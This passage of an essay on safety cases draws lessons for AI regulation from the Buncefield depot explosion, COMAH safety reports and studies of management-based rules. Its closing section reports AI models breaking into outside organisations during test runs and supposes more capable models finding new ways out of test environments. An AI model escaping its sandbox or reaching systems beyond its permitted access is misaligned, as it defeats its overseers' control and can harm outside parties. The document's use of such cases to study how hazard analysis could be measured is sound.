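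Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, and that a competent one would have found the danger. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that the writers would not start by assuming that the system was safe. The defence is reasonable, but if busy and confident people tend to turn safety cases into paperwork, a regulator has to plan for that, and one accident is not enough to show how often it happens.

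### Buncefield

Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, was already subject to COMAH's strictest duties when it exploded on 11 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* sets out the causes, which the authority could not publish in full until after the criminal trials.

A pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol. At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the control room's alarms did not sound. A separate switch, meant to stop the flow when the tank was nearly full, also failed. Petrol started spilling from the roof at about 5.37. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6.01. The fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled* (Marsh, 2026) reports 43 injuries and a cost of £894 million. More people might have been hurt on a working day, because a large industrial estate was next door.

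Any HAZOP team would think of overfilling when it applied the guide word MORE to the level in a tank, and Tank 912 had two protections against it, a gauge and a switch. The gauge had been sticking from time to time since August. The switch, fitted in July 2004, needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the firm that installed it thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off.

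According to the safety report, the site would carry out a management of change exercise whenever it replaced critical equipment, but nobody did one for the switch. The report also described the bunds (the walls around the tanks that hold back spilt fuel) as complying with industry codes. Their joints were neither leakproof nor fire-resistant, although the codes required both. A contractor had written the report, parts of which the authority later called "aspirational". The site belonged to a joint venture between Total and Chevron that had no employees of its own. Its board met twice a year and never scrutinised the report.

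The hazard analysis had gaps too. The risk assessments covered a fire in only one tank at a time, although the operator knew that a fire could spread. They allowed for a bund overflowing but not breaking. In the accident, more than 20 tanks burned, the bunds leaked, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. A better study could have predicted this, but probably not the force of the explosion, which the authority thought nobody could reasonably have anticipated given what was known at the time.

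Outside auditors had checked whether the site's management systems existed but not whether anyone used them. Illinois's annual audits of AI developers could fail in the same way if the auditors look only at documents.

After the explosion, the authority, the industry and trade unions agreed on higher standards for every UK site that stores large amounts of petrol, and drew up principles for how company boards should oversee process safety. The authority also changed how it regulated major hazard sites. HSE's *Buncefield response* lists research on revised planning arrangements around large petrol depots and on the quality of companies' overfill analyses. HSE also paid for a large programme of experiments and modelling, described in its *Buncefield investigation*, to find out how the vapour cloud formed and spread.

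Buncefield is strong evidence that a compulsory safety report can fail to prevent a disaster, even one that starts with a familiar hazard. It doesn't help much in judging whether such reports are worth having, because no one can investigate the accidents they prevent.

### Whether the law reduces accidents

No accident at a British chemical plant since 1974 has killed as many people as Flixborough. This is encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if the regulations had achieved nothing. Suppose that, without them, Britain would have had an accident on that scale once every 25 years on average. The chance of having none in the 42 years since 1984 would be

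e^(−42/25) ≈ 0.19,

or nearly one in five. It would take about 75 years without such an accident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Even that assumes somebody knew the earlier rate, which nobody can work out from a single explosion.

Much else changed over those years. HAZOP and better controls on modifications were spreading before CIMAH came into force. Planning authorities kept new homes away from some plants, computers took over more process control, and Britain lost much of its heavy chemical industry. Any of these changes could have reduced deaths.

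Counting smaller accidents provides more data, but the definition of a major accident has changed. The 1982 directive defined it in terms of serious danger, which left room for judgement. Its 1996 successor added numerical criteria. For example, governments must report to the European Commission any accident involving at least 5% of the quantity at which a safety report is required. For chlorine, that 5% is 1.25 tonnes. Such a change can make the number of reported accidents rise or fall even if safety stays the same.

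A fairer comparison would be between similar sites just above and below a threshold, such as Barrell's sites with 26 and 24 tonnes of butane. But if there were 100 sites on each side, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, we would expect only one accident per group in ten years, which is far too few to compare.

The American process safety rule is similarly hard to evaluate because it took effect nationwide in 1992, so researchers cannot easily compare states with and without it. In March 2005, with the rule in force, an explosion at a refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The investigation found management failings that the COMAH Competent Authority considered similar to those at Buncefield. Both accidents show that such laws can fail, but we cannot infer from them how often the laws prevent accidents.

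There is better evidence on everyday pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under the laws with those elsewhere. If, for example, releases fell by 30% at plants under the laws and by 20% elsewhere, a researcher would credit the laws with only the extra ten percentage points, because a national trend should affect both groups.

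Bennear found that plants under the laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to take steps to produce less pollution in the first place. The findings are relevant to the UK approach because a COMAH safety report works on the same principle as these laws.

The result does not automatically carry over to explosions. Plants release pollutants every day, so researchers have plenty of data and managers can see the effect of a change. Cutting waste can also save money immediately, whereas a company that prevents a rare explosion may never know it. The plants reported their own releases, which were measured by total weight, so a kilogram of a mild irritant counted as much as a kilogram of a powerful poison. States that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure, such as local pressure on polluters.

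### What researchers could measure for AI

Researchers would struggle to repeat Bennear's study for frontier AI. She had thousands of plants that the laws did not cover, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they usually release the same models everywhere. If California's law makes a developer more careful, people in Texas get the more carefully developed model too.

The percentages from chemical plants do not transfer to AI either. The Danish HAZOP's 35% depended on one batch plant and on a missing set of instructions. The Finnish results suggest that analysts find equipment faults more easily than mistakes by people and managers, and this pattern may be more general. If it holds for AI, developers' studies will probably be weakest on questions such as who can stop a job at night and whether anyone reads the alerts.

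Hazard analysis itself should be easier to test on AI systems than on chemical plants, because software is easy to copy. An outsider who did not know which questions the analysts would ask could plant a dozen flaws in a test environment. The developer could then give identical copies to two teams of analysts and compare their lists of hazards. The share of the planted flaws that each team found would measure its performance fairly directly, but only for the kinds of flaw the outsider had thought of.

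Minor incidents would also provide data much faster than explosions do. Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations three times in about 141,000 test runs. Suppose it introduced a hazard study for every test environment and then completed another 141,000 runs without a break-in. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of that would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so the result would be reasonable evidence of an improvement. But Anthropic would probably have changed its models and monitoring over the same period, so the result would not show that the hazard study was responsible. A more capable model might also find new ways out of the test environment, so the old rate would be a poor guide to what would have happened without the study.

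Fewer break-ins would also not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely. A developer might close the easy routes out of its test environments and leave open the one that only a much more capable model could find. Buncefield's managers had years of tank fillings without a major explosion, but they could learn very little about the switch from that record.
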